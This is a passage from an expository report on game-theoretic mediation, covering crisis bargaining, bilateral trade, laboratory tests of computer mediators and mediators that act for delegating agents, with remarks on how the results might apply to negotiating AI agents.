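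A mediator that seeks peace in every case therefore achieves it less often. *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (2021) makes the same point about a powerful mediator determined to rule out war, which can't let leaders fight as punishment for exaggerating. Hörner and colleagues conclude that a mediator unable to commit to quitting may do no better than direct talks. They also find that an arbitrator without that commitment does even worse, because there is no arbitration scheme that both parties would agree to join.

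Human mediators sometimes make such a commitment by setting a deadline. The working paper mentions the deadline George Mitchell set in the Northern Ireland negotiations and quotes Avi Gil, an architect of the Oslo peace process, who called a deadline "a great but risky tool". If the deadline passes and the mediator carries on, the parties will not take the next one seriously.

Software should be better than people at enforcing a rule that ends some sessions at random, because a program will follow the rule every time if nobody can override it. A language model with a general instruction to help the parties agree is a poor choice for this job, because it may keep suggesting compromises when the rule requires it to stop. It would be safer to have a language model conduct the interviews and a few lines of ordinary code decide when to end the session.

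A harder problem is that the parties may still make a deal after the mediator quits. In the example the mediator quits only after two strong reports, so when it does, each party learns that the other is strong. Both would then prefer an equal split to fighting, and nothing stops them from agreeing on one. If weak parties expect this, the threat of quitting no longer deters them from lying. Hörner and colleagues reply that parties who have just failed to agree with a mediator's help are unlikely to resume talks by themselves, and that leaders who have publicly threatened war may find it hard to back down. Neither reason applies well to AI agents, which can reopen talks within seconds and may have no public to answer to. Their mediator would probably need a way to make the breakdown last, such as a waiting period that both principals have agreed to.

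### When the mediator adds something

Even in this model, with θ = 0.7 and p = 1, the mediator beats direct talks only if the probability that a party is strong is between 40% and about 57%. Above that range, a strong party is so likely to meet another strong one that it accepts an equal split without any talks. Below it, a weak party can fairly safely claim to be strong, because its opponent is probably weak too. If only a quarter of parties are strong, the mediator has to quit whenever both claim to be strong and in 40% of disputes between a strong and a weak party. It then has no equal splits left to offer strong parties, so it has nothing to hide, and war occurs in 21.25% of cases whether the parties use a mediator, an arbitrator or direct talks.

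Within the range where the mediator helps, an increase in the number of strong parties makes war less likely with mediation but more likely without it. Mediation might therefore encourage parties to arm before the talks.

The mediator helps in more cases when war is more destructive. If a strong party always beats a weak one and war destroys more than a third of the pie, the mediator does better than truthful direct talks whenever an equal split alone would not keep the peace. In this case it also has to deal with a second kind of lie, in which a strong party claims to be weak, learns that its opponent really is weak, and attacks.

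In an example with θ = 0.6, p = 1 and q = 1/4, a strong party could gain by claiming to be weak if the mediator always proposed an equal split to two weak parties. It would attack when offered half, since its opponent would then most likely be weak, and accept when offered 0.4, since it would then know that its opponent was strong. This strategy would yield about 0.543, compared with 0.525 for honesty. The mediator can remove the advantage by proposing a 0.6/0.4 split in about 24% of disputes between two weak parties, so that a party offered 0.4 can no longer be sure its opponent is strong. War occurs in 3.6% of cases under this rule, compared with 6.25% in the best truthful direct talks.

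Hörner and colleagues prove that when a mediator beats truthful direct talks, the parties can't match it by sometimes lying at random, at least with one exchange of messages. Their simulations suggest that a second round doesn't help either, but they have no proof for longer conversations, which could in principle do better. This gap matters more for AI agents than for diplomats, because AI agents can easily exchange thousands of messages.

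*The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* (2023) studies a simpler kind of game, in which one player has information and the other has to act on it. The players communicate through "cheap talk", meaning messages that commit nobody to anything and don't themselves affect payoffs. If the player who acts has only two options, a mediator can't raise either player's best equilibrium payoff above what they could reach through long direct talks.

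### When the secret is the cost of fighting

The mediator's advantage disappears if the parties are hiding how much they would lose by fighting rather than how strong they are. *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) illustrates this with two countries, where the first makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. In the example, the first country has a 40% chance of winning a war and would lose 0.1 by fighting, so war is worth 0.3 to it. The second country would lose either 0.1 or 0.5 by fighting, with equal probability, so war is worth 0.5 or 0.1 to it.

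If the first country demands half the pie, the second always accepts. If it demands 0.9, the second accepts only when its cost is high, and the first country expects 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. It therefore demands 0.9, and war breaks out half the time. A mediator could prevent this if it learned the second country's cost and passed it on. But a high-cost country would get 0.1 by telling the truth and 0.5 by claiming a low cost, so it has as much reason to lie to the mediator as to its opponent.

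Fey and Ramsay prove a general version of this. They allow any bargaining procedure, any number of private or public messages, and a mediator with any bias or none. Each country can always reject a settlement and fight, and the mediator knows only what the countries tell it. Under those conditions, mediation and direct talks have exactly the same possible equilibrium outcomes.

Their proof shows how two parties can replace the mediator. Each announces its cost and a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers, drop any whole part, and use the result to pick an outcome with the odds the mediator would have used. As long as one party chooses its number at random, the other can't influence the draw. If either departs from the chosen outcome, they go to war. Two AI agents could easily run this procedure, but they would need a way to make their announcements at the same time.

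The contrast with Hörner and colleagues comes from what a party learns about its own prospects. If my opponent is weak, I will do better in a war, so whether I accept an equal split depends on how strong I believe my opponent is. A mediator can influence that belief by keeping my opponent's strength secret. My opponent's cost of fighting doesn't change my own payoff from war or the least I will accept, so hiding it from me achieves nothing.

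A designer of AI mediators should therefore ask what kind of information the agents are hiding. A good legal case, a better weapon or a stronger technical position affects both sides' prospects in a conflict, while patience, budget and how much the principal cares about the issue mostly affect only one side. Real disputes usually involve both kinds of information, and neither model covers that combination.

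Fey and Ramsay's theorem also implies that a mediator could help more if it had its own source of information. Fey and Ramsay cite a study by Burcu Savun in which mediators with a great deal of independent information had a 39.7% predicted chance of success, compared with 1.4% for those with none. Savun measured information by a mediator's diplomatic missions, trade and alliances with the parties, and the influence that comes with those ties may explain part of the difference.

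The other evidence they give is mixed. In their reanalysis of data on 688 international crises, mediators who only carried information had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended. In an experiment by Wilkenfeld and colleagues, 212 students took part in simulations of a border dispute between Ecuador and Peru. A mediator who could only relay messages and act as a sounding board did not improve the students' payoffs and may have lowered them, which fits the theorem. But pairs with such a mediator reached agreement more often than pairs without one. People may find it easier to talk through a third party. The theorem leaves out this benefit, and AI agents may not share it.

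Rival firms face a similar problem when they report to a common pricing service. In Dai and Merotto's *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026), each firm tells a mediator its private information and receives a recommended price, with no payments or enforcement. If the private information is about costs, the mediator can't learn anything useful. A firm with high costs wants to charge a high price, but it gains less than a low-cost firm when rivals charge more, because it earns less on each sale. As a result, no pricing rule that uses the firms' reports can get them both to report honestly and to follow the recommended prices.

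If the firms are hiding how strong their demand is, the mediator can sometimes get honest reports by offering information. A firm that reports low demand has to accept that its rivals will charge less on average. In return, when every firm has reported low demand, the mediator sometimes tells them so, which helps each firm set its own price. This trade is worthwhile only if the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average. When it works, every firm is at least as well off as without the mediator. Direct public messages achieve nothing in the same market if prices are above cost. The firms' gain may come at their customers' expense, and US regulators have pursued the rent-setting software company RealPage over a service of this kind.

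### What a mediator can do in a sale

In an ordinary sale, only the seller knows their cost and only the buyer knows how much they value the item. The impossibility theorem mentioned earlier, from Myerson and Satterthwaite's *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), shows that no voluntary, unsubsidised scheme can secure every worthwhile trade. It applies when the possible costs and values are spread over overlapping ranges, so neither side can be sure a trade is worthwhile.

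In their standard example, the seller's cost and the buyer's value are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A mediator with enough money could make honesty the best choice by charging the buyer the seller's reported cost and paying the seller the buyer's reported value. If the cost is 0.5 and the value is 0.8, the buyer pays 0.5, the seller receives 0.8, and the mediator loses 0.3. Neither party can improve its price by lying, because its report affects only whether the trade happens. But the mediator loses an amount equal to the entire gain from every trade, which averages 1/6 per pair of traders. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no scheme can achieve the same result with a smaller subsidy.

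Without a subsidy, the best mediator lets the trade go ahead only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. Only 56% of the worthwhile trades happen, but the missed trades have the smallest gains, so the traders still get 84% of the total possible gain. The failed sale at the start of this report, with limits of 22.4 and 26.6, could easily have been one of these missed trades. If both limits had come from the same range, 20 wide, the best mediator would have required a gap of 5, and the actual gap was 4.2.

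The traders can do equally well without a mediator. Suppose both name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In one equilibrium, a seller with cost c asks for ⅔c + ¼ and a buyer with value v offers ⅔v + 1/12, so they trade exactly when the value exceeds the cost by at least ¼. With a cost of 0.3 and a value of 0.7, they name 0.45 and 0.55 and trade at 0.5. With a cost of 0.5 and a value of 0.7, the seller asks for 0.583, the buyer offers 0.55, and they miss a gain of 0.2. To produce the same result, an honest mediator would have to build these exaggerations into its own rule.

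A mediator that works for its own profit makes things worse. In the same example, the most profitable rule for a broker that controls all trade between the two sides requires a gap of 1/2. Only a quarter of the worthwhile trades then happen, half of the possible gain is lost, and the broker keeps half of the rest. A marketplace that charges AI agents for mediation would have the same incentive to block deals with small gains, unless competition or a flat fee removed it.

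Some of the impossibility theorem's assumptions can fail in practice. The theorem assumes that the seller's cost and the buyer's value can each lie anywhere within a range. If the cost can instead only be 1 or 4 and the value only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 secures every worthwhile trade. The theorem also assumes that a trader values an extra dollar equally whatever else it has. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop this assumption and find that fully efficient trade is possible if the traders' preferences don't respond too strongly to their private information.

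A sale is harder to mediate when the seller knows something that affects what the item is worth to the buyer, such as the condition of a used car. *Optimal Mediation Mechanism in Bilateral Trade*, by Fan, Shen and colleagues, studies a mediator that can question both sides, charge fees and recommend a trade, but can't make them follow its advice. When better goods also cost the seller more, any rule that gets honest reports and that the parties will obey must recommend either every trade or none, so its advice isn't useful. The mediator can do better if it can veto a trade. Like quitting in the war model, a veto lets the mediator withhold a deal that the parties would otherwise make.

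All these results assume that the parties know their own positions before they talk to the mediator. *Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) models a mediator that meets the parties separately, helps each gradually discover what a settlement is worth to it, and proposes terms along the way. In this model, the process always leads to an efficient settlement, which a mediator with a fixed one-step procedure can't guarantee. A mediator could help the agents in Anthropic's book-trading trial this way only if it or the agents could ask the principals more questions during the talks.

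## A computer mediator tested in the laboratory

In theory, the optimal mediation rule cuts the risk of war from 20% to 12.5%, but only if both parties are honest and accept every proposal. Casella and colleagues tested whether people behave that way. They recruited 144 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Columbia University and Barnard College, for 12 sessions of 12 people each. Their working paper dates from 2020. According to Casella's *CV* (2026), the *Journal of the European Economic Association* published a version in 2025 as *On the Fragility of Mediation*.

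### How the experiment worked

In each round, two subjects played the previous section's dispute over a pie of 100 points, so fighting was worth 70 points to a strong subject facing a weak one and 35 points to each subject if both had the same strength. The chance of being strong was 1/2 in half of the sessions and 1/3 in the other half. Subjects got a new strength and a new anonymous partner every round.

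After ten practice rounds, every subject played under three treatments. For 20 rounds, the partners sent each other direct messages. Each partner claimed to be strong, claimed to be weak or stayed silent. Each then demanded 30, 50 or 70 points or walked out. They fought if either walked out or their demands totaled more than 100 points.

For another 20 rounds, subjects sent the same messages privately to a computer, which applied the optimal rule and kept it displayed on a screen. In the sessions with a 1/2 chance of being strong, this was the rule worked through in the previous section. In the other sessions, the computer proposed an equal split when both subjects claimed to be weak and always quit when both claimed to be strong. When only one claimed to be strong, it proposed a 70/30 split three times out of four and otherwise quit. Half of the sessions began with the direct-message rounds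 and the other half with the computer rounds.

In the remaining 30 rounds, a third subject acted as mediator, and everyone took a turn in the role. Human mediators had no published rule and could recommend whatever they liked. They earned 60 points if both sides accepted the recommendation, 20 if either side rejected it, and 40 for quitting. The payment for quitting gave them some reason to quit hopeless cases, but they had no way to commit to doing so.

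### More honesty, but no more peace

| | Weak subjects who said so (1/2 strong) | Peace (1/2 strong) | Weak subjects who said so (1/3 strong) | Peace (1/3 strong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct messages** | 31% | 57% | 30% | 49% |
| **Human mediator** | 38% | 50% | 49% | 40% |
| **Computer mediator** | 57% | 55% | 64% | 46% |
| **Optimal rule in theory** | 100% | 87.5% | 100% | 77.8% |

Weak subjects were about twice as likely to admit their weakness to the computer as to their opponent. Strong subjects told the truth more than 80% of the time in the first group of sessions and more than 65% in the second, with no clear difference between treatments. Yet the computer brought peace no more often than direct messages did. Human mediators did worse than both, bringing peace about eight percentage points less often than direct messages.

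Direct talks did roughly as well as expected. The 80% peace rate from the previous section requires a random draw that both sides can see, which the subjects did not have. Without one, Casella and colleagues' equilibria for direct talks give about 59% peace when half the subjects are strong and either 44% or 35% when a third are. Surprisingly, the computer mediator fell more than 30 percentage points short of its expected peace rate, even though it followed the optimal rule perfectly.

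When half the subjects were strong, two kinds of behaviour caused most of the extra conflict. Weak subjects claimed to be strong in 38% of cases (counting silence as the computer did, according to the odds of each type), which made the computer quit more often. Strong subjects who had reported honestly rejected 36% of the equal splits they were offered. Judging from the reported rates, about 75% of disputes would have ended peacefully if subjects had lied as often as they did but accepted proposals as the theory assumes. The figure would have been about 70% if they had been fully honest but rejected proposals as often as they did. The two behaviours together reduced it to 55%.

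The human mediators followed something like the optimal rule without knowing it, and they too quit more often when fewer subjects were strong. But they were reluctant to quit when both sides claimed to be strong. In the sessions with a 1/2 chance of strength, they quit in 36% of those cases, compared with 50% under the optimal rule. Subjects were also less honest with a human mediator. This fits the warning that a mediator too eager for peace encourages weak parties to lie, but the lack of a public rule may also explain it.

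### One rule, several equilibria

Casella and colleagues give three reasons for the computer's poor results. One is that the optimal rule has several equilibria, and nothing in the rule leads the parties to choose the peaceful one.

Suppose every party is honest, but strong parties expect each other to reject equal splits. A strong party's acceptance then matters only if its opponent is weak, since a strong opponent will fight anyway. Against a weak opponent, a strong party gets 70 from fighting and 50 from the split, so it rejects the split. Two weak parties still always settle, but a strong and a weak party settle only when the mediator proposes 70/30, and two strong parties never settle. With equal numbers of strong and weak parties, the peace rate is 56% instead of 87.5%.

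This worse equilibrium is also the more stable of the two. In the peaceful one, a strong party offered an equal split expects 50 points whether it accepts or fights. In the worse one, it expects 50 from fighting and only about 41 from accepting. In other equilibria, some parties lie and the peace rate can be as low as 12.5%.

The subjects did not settle on any of these equilibria. Of the 72 who played with a 1/2 chance of being strong, five followed the peaceful equilibrium in every round. Four were always honest but rejected every equal split when strong. Most of the others did something in between.

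### How a few lies undo obfuscation

Obfuscation works only if a strong party offered an equal split trusts the odds that its opponent is strong too.

If one weak party in ten claims to be strong and everyone else is honest, peace falls only slightly, from 87.5% to about 85%, provided strong parties keep accepting equal splits. But because some parties that claim to be strong are now bluffing, a strong party offered an equal split has slightly more reason to think its opponent is weak. It therefore expects 50.3 points from fighting and 50 from accepting. If strong parties reject equal splits for the extra 0.3 points, peace falls to 53%.

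Casella and colleagues prove that whenever the optimal rule uses obfuscation, strong parties do best to reject every equal split if they expect any lying at all. The proof assumes that parties care only about their average payoff. A party that dislikes risk might accept the split despite some lying, but the researchers found no convincing evidence in the subjects' other choices that risk aversion explained their behaviour.

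A mediator can avoid this problem by giving up obfuscation. When half the parties are strong, the best rule without obfuscation achieves 80% peace in theory instead of 87.5%, which only matches the best direct talks in the previous section. But it is much more robust to lying. A strong party offered an equal split knows that its opponent also claimed to be strong, and accepting remains a best reply even if up to three quarters of weak parties lie, as long as other strong parties accept too.

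The experiment did not test this rule, which might well also have produced less peace than the theory predicts. In the sessions with a 1/3 chance of strength, the computer's rule also involved no obfuscation, and the rate of peace was still 32 points below the prediction.

### Mistakes that cost little

In those sessions, strong subjects often claimed to be weak and then rejected the computer's proposal, which lost them no points. Against a weak opponent, a strong subject got 70 points either by being honest and accepting the proposed 70/30 split or by lying and then fighting. Against another strong subject, both approaches led to a fight and 35 points. Only the weak opponent was worse off, getting nothing from the fight instead of 30 points from the settlement. Casella and colleagues suggest that some subjects may have wanted to decide for themselves whether to fight, instead of leaving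 it to the computer.

Most mistakes in the other sessions also cost subjects little. The researchers compared each subject's expected earnings with the most that subject could have expected, given how everyone else played. Over 90% of subjects in the strong role and 64% in the weak role fell less than 5% short of that maximum. With random play, only 11% to 21% of weak subjects would have come that close, depending on the session type, so the subjects were clearly not choosing blindly. Although they played well enough for themselves, their choices still led to a great deal of conflict.

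Experience barely helped. Peace became more common by only about a tenth of a percentage point per round.

The researchers mainly suggest changing the rule so that honesty and acceptance are strictly better than the alternatives, even if this makes the rule less effective on paper. They also suggest looking for rules that are simpler to reason about. As the previous section showed, there is little room for the first change if the mediator keeps using obfuscation. A rule may therefore achieve more peace in practice even though it gives up more in theory.

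### A mediator that did help

A deliberately imperfect mediator did better in a simpler game. In *Mediated Talk*, Blume, Lai and Lim (2019) studied a sender who has information that a receiver needs in order to act. They chose payoffs under which direct messages could convey nothing in equilibrium. The mediator sometimes garbled the sender's message, which in theory gave the sender a reason to be truthful.

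Without the mediator, senders revealed too much at first but increasingly sent the same message whatever they knew. With the mediator, they tended to send different messages in different situations, though they still revealed less than the theory predicted. Mediation raised payoffs moderately.

The wording of the messages also mattered. In the published version, Blume, Lai and Lim (2023) report that mediation improved the flow of information with several sets of messages that fitted the mediator's rule, but not with a set that didn't. Standard game theory gives little reason to expect this, because relabelling the messages doesn't change the payoffs. A model in which people start from a message's literal meaning and reason only a few steps from there correctly predicted the results.

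These gains are consistent with the Columbia results because the games differed. Only one player in Blume's game had private information, and neither could start a war by turning down a proposal. Direct talk was also bound to do badly there, so it was easier for the mediator to beat. In both experiments, people were more truthful when they communicated through a mediator, but whether this leads to better outcomes depends on what they do next.

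A more recent experiment also found no general benefit. In *When Does Mediation Work?*, Brunetti, Ferreira and Tarroux had subjects bargain after a task in which it was unclear whether effort or luck had decided who did better. Mediators' recommendations did not systematically make agreements more frequent, faster or fairer. In preliminary results, subjects who trusted the mediator reached more agreements than subjects without one, but trusting people may find it easier to agree even without a mediator.

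### What would change with software parties

All of these subjects were human, so we can only infer how the results apply to AI agents. Mistakes that reduce a player's payoff only slightly are the problem most likely to shrink. An agent that can calculate its best reply has no reason to accept a 5% loss, and developers can let it practise for far more than 20 rounds. But calculation doesn't help when two choices have exactly the same payoff. In the sessions with a 1/3 chance of strength, a strong agent would still have no selfish reason to prefer honesty to lying and fighting, so the mediator or the agent's developer would have to supply one.

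Better calculation could make peace less likely. When the chance of being strong was 1/2, strong subjects accepted 64% of equal splits after an honest report, though they would have done slightly better by fighting, given how often others lied. If they had calculated correctly and rejected every equal split while everyone else behaved as before, the peace rate would have fallen from 55% to about 38%. Weak agents that calculated well would lie less, since honesty was the best choice for weak subjects in the experiment. But if strong agents kept rejecting equal splits, the peace rate still could not exceed 56%.

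The fragility of obfuscation would therefore remain, because it comes from the arithmetic of the rule and not from human error. Suspecting that some other agents are badly built or badly trained is enough for an agent to reject an equal split, even if it sees no lying. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2014), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation under Perfect and Almost Perfect Information*, found this kind of doubt in people when they tested a different scheme for getting traders to tell the truth about what a good is worth. The scheme often failed even when both traders knew the value, because they didn't trust each other to behave rationally. Agents from many developers would have similar grounds for doubt, unless they could verify how the others make decisions.

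The choice between equilibria would also remain, but software may offer a better way to handle it. Developers could build in a shared default, such as accepting every proposal from a certified mediator, and copies of one model might coordinate on it without any agreement. The default would last only while no developer gained by changing it, so it would again need a rule with some margin.

The parties might also prefer a different mediator. Kim and Lim (2026, *Toward an Understanding of Optimal Mediation Choice*) study in the laboratory how a party that already has private information chooses a mediator. In their setting, the theory predicts that the party will not choose the one that makes peace most likely.

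## Mediators that act for the parties

Where advice fails, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a mediator can help by making the players' moves for them. The game theorists Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed such a mediator in 2006. As Tennenholtz explains in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* (2008), the mediator can't force anyone to use it, so any player can act alone. Its only power is that players can rely on it to follow its published rule.

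*Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, by Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues, defines this mediator precisely. Each player can either choose an action or delegate to the mediator. For each group T of players who might delegate, the mediator publishes a probability distribution ψ(T) over combinations of actions for the members of T. Once the players have chosen, the mediator draws a combination from the distribution for the group that delegated and plays it for them, while everyone else plays their own action. The rule ψ is a mediated equilibrium if each player does best by delegating when all the others delegate. The mediator needs three distributions for two players (one for the pair and one for each player alone) and 1,023 for ten players.

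This mediator can achieve everything that a mediator that only gives advice can, because it can draw the same recommendations and carry them out itself. It can often achieve more, because its moves can depend on which parties have refused to delegate.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma with delegation

In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. As before, the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone.

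| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **A delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Delegating gives A the same payoff as defecting if B cooperates or defects, and 2 instead of 1 if B delegates. It is therefore never worse than defecting, and it always beats cooperating directly.

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If B is certain to defect, A gets 1 whether it defects or delegates, so it has no reason to switch. But even a small chance that B will delegate makes delegating strictly better for A. In the dispute over the pie, by contrast, even a little suspicion made strong parties fight.

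A mediator with some money could remove the bad equilibrium by promising 0.1 to any player who delegates alone. Depending on what B does, A would then get 3.1, 1.1 or 2 from delegating, compared with 3, 1 or 1 from defecting. Both players should therefore delegate, so the mediator never has to pay. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, in *Group Dominant Strategies*, study mediators that combine delegation with promised payments in this way.

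Delegation also works in other games. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, states a general theorem that a mediator can support any outcome that every player prefers to some Nash equilibrium of the original game. If one player doesn't delegate, the mediator plays the other players' strategies from that equilibrium. The player who stayed out then gets at most its equilibrium payoff, so it does better by delegating.

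### Resisting groups

Even in a Nash equilibrium, several players may gain by changing their strategies together. In a strong equilibrium, no group can change strategies together so that every member gains. Mutual defection is not a strong equilibrium, because both players gain if they switch to cooperation together. A mediator's rule is a strong mediated equilibrium if delegation by everyone is a strong equilibrium. Mutual delegation in the table above is a strong equilibrium, since no outcome gives both players more than 2.

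*Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) illustrates the problem with an example in which three pirates share 300 coins. If exactly two pirates defect, they take 150 each and the third gets nothing. Otherwise, each gets 100. No pirate gains by defecting alone, but any two gain by defecting together.

A mediator can prevent this by cooperating for its delegators when at least two pirates delegate, and by defecting for a pirate who delegates alone. Two pirates who stay out then can't both gain. If both defect, the mediator defects for the third, and each pirate gets 100. If only one of the two defects, that pirate gets 150 but the other gets nothing.

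Geffner and Tennenholtz suggest a different remedy, in which nobody hands over a move. They add an option to betray, which lets a pirate take all 300 coins from a partner who defects. They prove that a designer can protect any Nash equilibrium with such extra actions. The protection works only if conspirators have reason to betray each other and the designer can set the rewards and penalties.

Tennenholtz reports two general results for symmetric games, in which all players have the same options and the payoffs don't depend on who is who. If the game is balanced, there is a strong mediated equilibrium with the highest possible total payoff. A game is balanced, roughly, if the players can share the total so that no group could secure more by itself. For any symmetric game, a mediator can resist every group of up to k players if k! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k) divides the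 number of players. A mediator can therefore protect twelve agents against groups of up to three, because 3! = 6 divides 12. For ten agents, the result guarantees protection only against pairs.

An example adapted from Davis and colleagues shows why symmetry helps. Ten agents each send a job to one of two machines. The slow machine always costs its user 1.1. The fast one is free unless all ten agents use it, in which case each pays 1. Every agent prefers the fast machine whatever the others do, so all ten use it and pay 10 in total. Advice can't help, because an agent told to use the slow machine would disobey. But if all ten delegate to the mediator, it can send one at random to the slow machine, which cuts the total cost to 1.1, or 0.11 each on average. If one agent doesn't delegate, the mediator sends the other nine to the fast machine, so that agent pays at least 1.

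This lottery is fair because the agents are interchangeable. When two jobs differ in size and delays are proportional to the load, Davis and colleagues show that the best mediated equilibrium can be up to about 21% worse than the optimum. With other kinds of delay, a mediator sometimes can't improve on the best Nash equilibrium. Parties to real disputes are rarely interchangeable, so the results for symmetric games probably overstate what a mediator could do for them.

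### Punishing outsiders or helping delegators

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator can punish an outsider without lowering the delegator's payoff, because defecting is the delegator's best move anyway. In other games, punishing an outsider can lower it. In Aumann's game of Chicken, a mediator could swerve for both players and give each a payoff of 6, compared with 5.25 from the best advice. But if it also swerved for a player who delegated alone, the other player would do better to stay out, dare and get 7. The mediator therefore has to threaten to dare if only one player delegates. If the outsider dares anyway, the delegator gets 0 instead of the 2 it could have had by swerving.

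A milder threat, in which the mediator dares for a lone delegator one time in seven, is enough. An outsider who dares then gets 7 × 6/7 = 6 on average, the same as from delegating. The delegator expects about 1.7 against such an outsider, only slightly less than 2.

*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) compares the harshest kind of mediator with one that makes no threats. The Punishing Mediator maximises the total payoff if everyone delegates, and otherwise chooses the delegators' actions to do the most harm to the players who didn't delegate. With the Pareto Mediator, each player names an action and says whether it wants to delegate. The mediator calculates what each delegator would get if everyone took the action they named. It then chooses the delegators' actions to maximise their total payoff without giving any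 of them less than that amount.

If both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma name "defect" and delegate, their baseline is 1 each, and the mediator replaces mutual defection with mutual cooperation. If one names "cooperate" and the other "defect", the baseline is 0 and 3. The mediator can't change anything, because no other outcome gives the second player 3. In Chicken, two players who name "dare" and delegate get 6 each. But a player who names "dare" will crash if the other dares without delegating. A player can also still get 7 by daring without delegating, if the other player knows this is certain to happen.

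In a two-player game, delegating an action to the Pareto Mediator is never worse than taking that action directly. This guarantee fails with three or more players, because a player that does not delegate may gain more from the others' cooperation than it would by joining them.

McAleer and colleagues tested both mediators with software agents that learn by trial and error. In small games with random payoffs, the Punishing Mediator could match the Pareto Mediator when two players had two actions each. It fell further behind as the number of players or actions grew, and few agents delegated to it when they had many actions.

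The researchers also simulated a restaurant booking platform using Yelp reviews. If even one diner refused to delegate, the Punishing Mediator sent everyone who had delegated to that diner's restaurant, which left everyone worse off. The Pareto Mediator moved delegating diners only to free tables that they should like at least as much as their first choice. When the platform knew the diners' tastes, this worked nearly as well as having a central planner assign every table. When their tastes depended mostly on things the platform couldn't see, the Pareto Mediator still beat having no mediator. It also did much better than the planner, because diners could refuse to delegate.

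In another game, two agents collected apples that would stop growing if nobody cleaned a river. The agents learned to delegate to the Pareto Mediator every time, and both their average reward and the worse-off agent's reward rose well above their levels without a mediator. They never learned to delegate to the Punishing Mediator. When one agent tried it, the other usually hadn't delegated, and both did badly.

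These are strong results against maximum punishment, but McAleer and colleagues did not test a milder threat like the one in Chicken. The Pareto Mediator's guarantee also depends on knowing the payoffs. If the mediator misjudges what a delegator wants, it can make that delegator worse off.

### Training the mediator and the agents together

A mediator can also learn how severe its threats need to be. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) trained a mediator alongside the agents it served. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program plays a game many times and gradually favours the actions that bring more reward. Each agent pursued only its own reward and could choose to delegate to the mediator, a separate neural network that acted for the agents that delegated. The mediator received the sum of those agents' rewards and learned a policy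 for each possible group of delegators.

If the mediator simply maximises this sum, agents may not want to delegate to it. Ivanov and colleagues add two constraints to address this. The first is a participation constraint, which the paper calls incentive compatibility. It requires that an agent that joins expect at least as much as it would get by staying out while the others stayed in. The second, the encouragement constraint, requires that an agent that stays out not expect more than it would get by joining.

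The training method enforces both constraints by changing the mediator's objective. When the mediator acts for agent i in a group C, it maximises

Σ rⱼ (for every j in C) + λᵢrᵢ − Σ μₖrₖ (for every k outside C),

where r is an agent's reward. The weight λᵢ rises whenever agent i would do better outside the group, so the mediator pays more attention to that agent's interests. The weight μₖ rises whenever outsider k does better than it would inside, so the mediator becomes less willing to let it benefit from the group's cooperation. Both weights fall when the constraints hold with room to spare. To make these comparisons during training, the mediator needs access to every agent's observations and rewards.

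The constraints weren't needed in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, where agents delegated about 96% of the time and the mediator learned to cooperate almost only when both had delegated. They mattered in a game where three agents could each contribute one unit to a common fund, which was then doubled and split equally among all three. If all three contribute, each gains 1. If only two contribute, each of them gains 1/3, while the third gains 4/3.

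A mediator that only maximises its delegators' total reward will contribute for any two agents that delegate, so the third prefers to stay out. If it contributes for a pair only 75% of the time, the outsider's expected gain falls to 0.75 × 4/3 = 1, the same as from joining. The constrained mediator learned a policy close to this, contributing 77% of the time. Agents delegated to it 92% of the time, compared with 66% for the unconstrained mediator, and the average reward rose from 0.65 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 10 or 25 agents, the unconstrained mediator scored close to 0, while the constrained one still scored above 0.8.

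Another test shows that voluntary mediation can lead to very unequal payoffs. Two agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs in the table above, but the second agent could also sacrifice its own payoff, leaving it with 0 and giving the first agent 5. When both delegated, the unconstrained mediator usually chose the sacrifice, because a total of 5 is more than the 4 from mutual cooperation. The second agent therefore almost never delegated. The constrained mediator chose cooperation 60% of the time and the sacrifice 40% of the time, and both agents nearly always delegated. The first agent received about 3.2 and the second about 1.2, barely more than the 1 from mutual defection.

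The length of the commitment also made a large difference. In one two-round game, the first agent lost 1 from mutual cooperation in the first round but gained 2 from it in the second, while mutual defection earned it nothing. It delegated in the first round only 1% of the time when agents could decide separately in each round, but 99% of the time when they had to delegate for both rounds or neither. When agents in a ten-round, three-agent version of the common-fund game had to delegate for the whole game or not at all, the constrained mediator's score rose from 0.48 to 0.99, and even the unconstrained mediator scored 0.96. A longer commitment lets the mediator balance losses in one round against gains in another, but it requires the parties to trust the mediator for longer.

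Ivanov and colleagues chose simple games with known best outcomes, so their tests don't show that the method would work in a real negotiation. The constraints cover only agents that leave one at a time, not groups that leave together. Checking every possible group would be much harder, because the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of agents.

### What delegation requires

Delegation works only if the parties can hand over their actions completely. An agent that delegated but also secretly acted for itself could exploit the others. Ivanov and colleagues avoid this by having one central system carry out the delegated moves.

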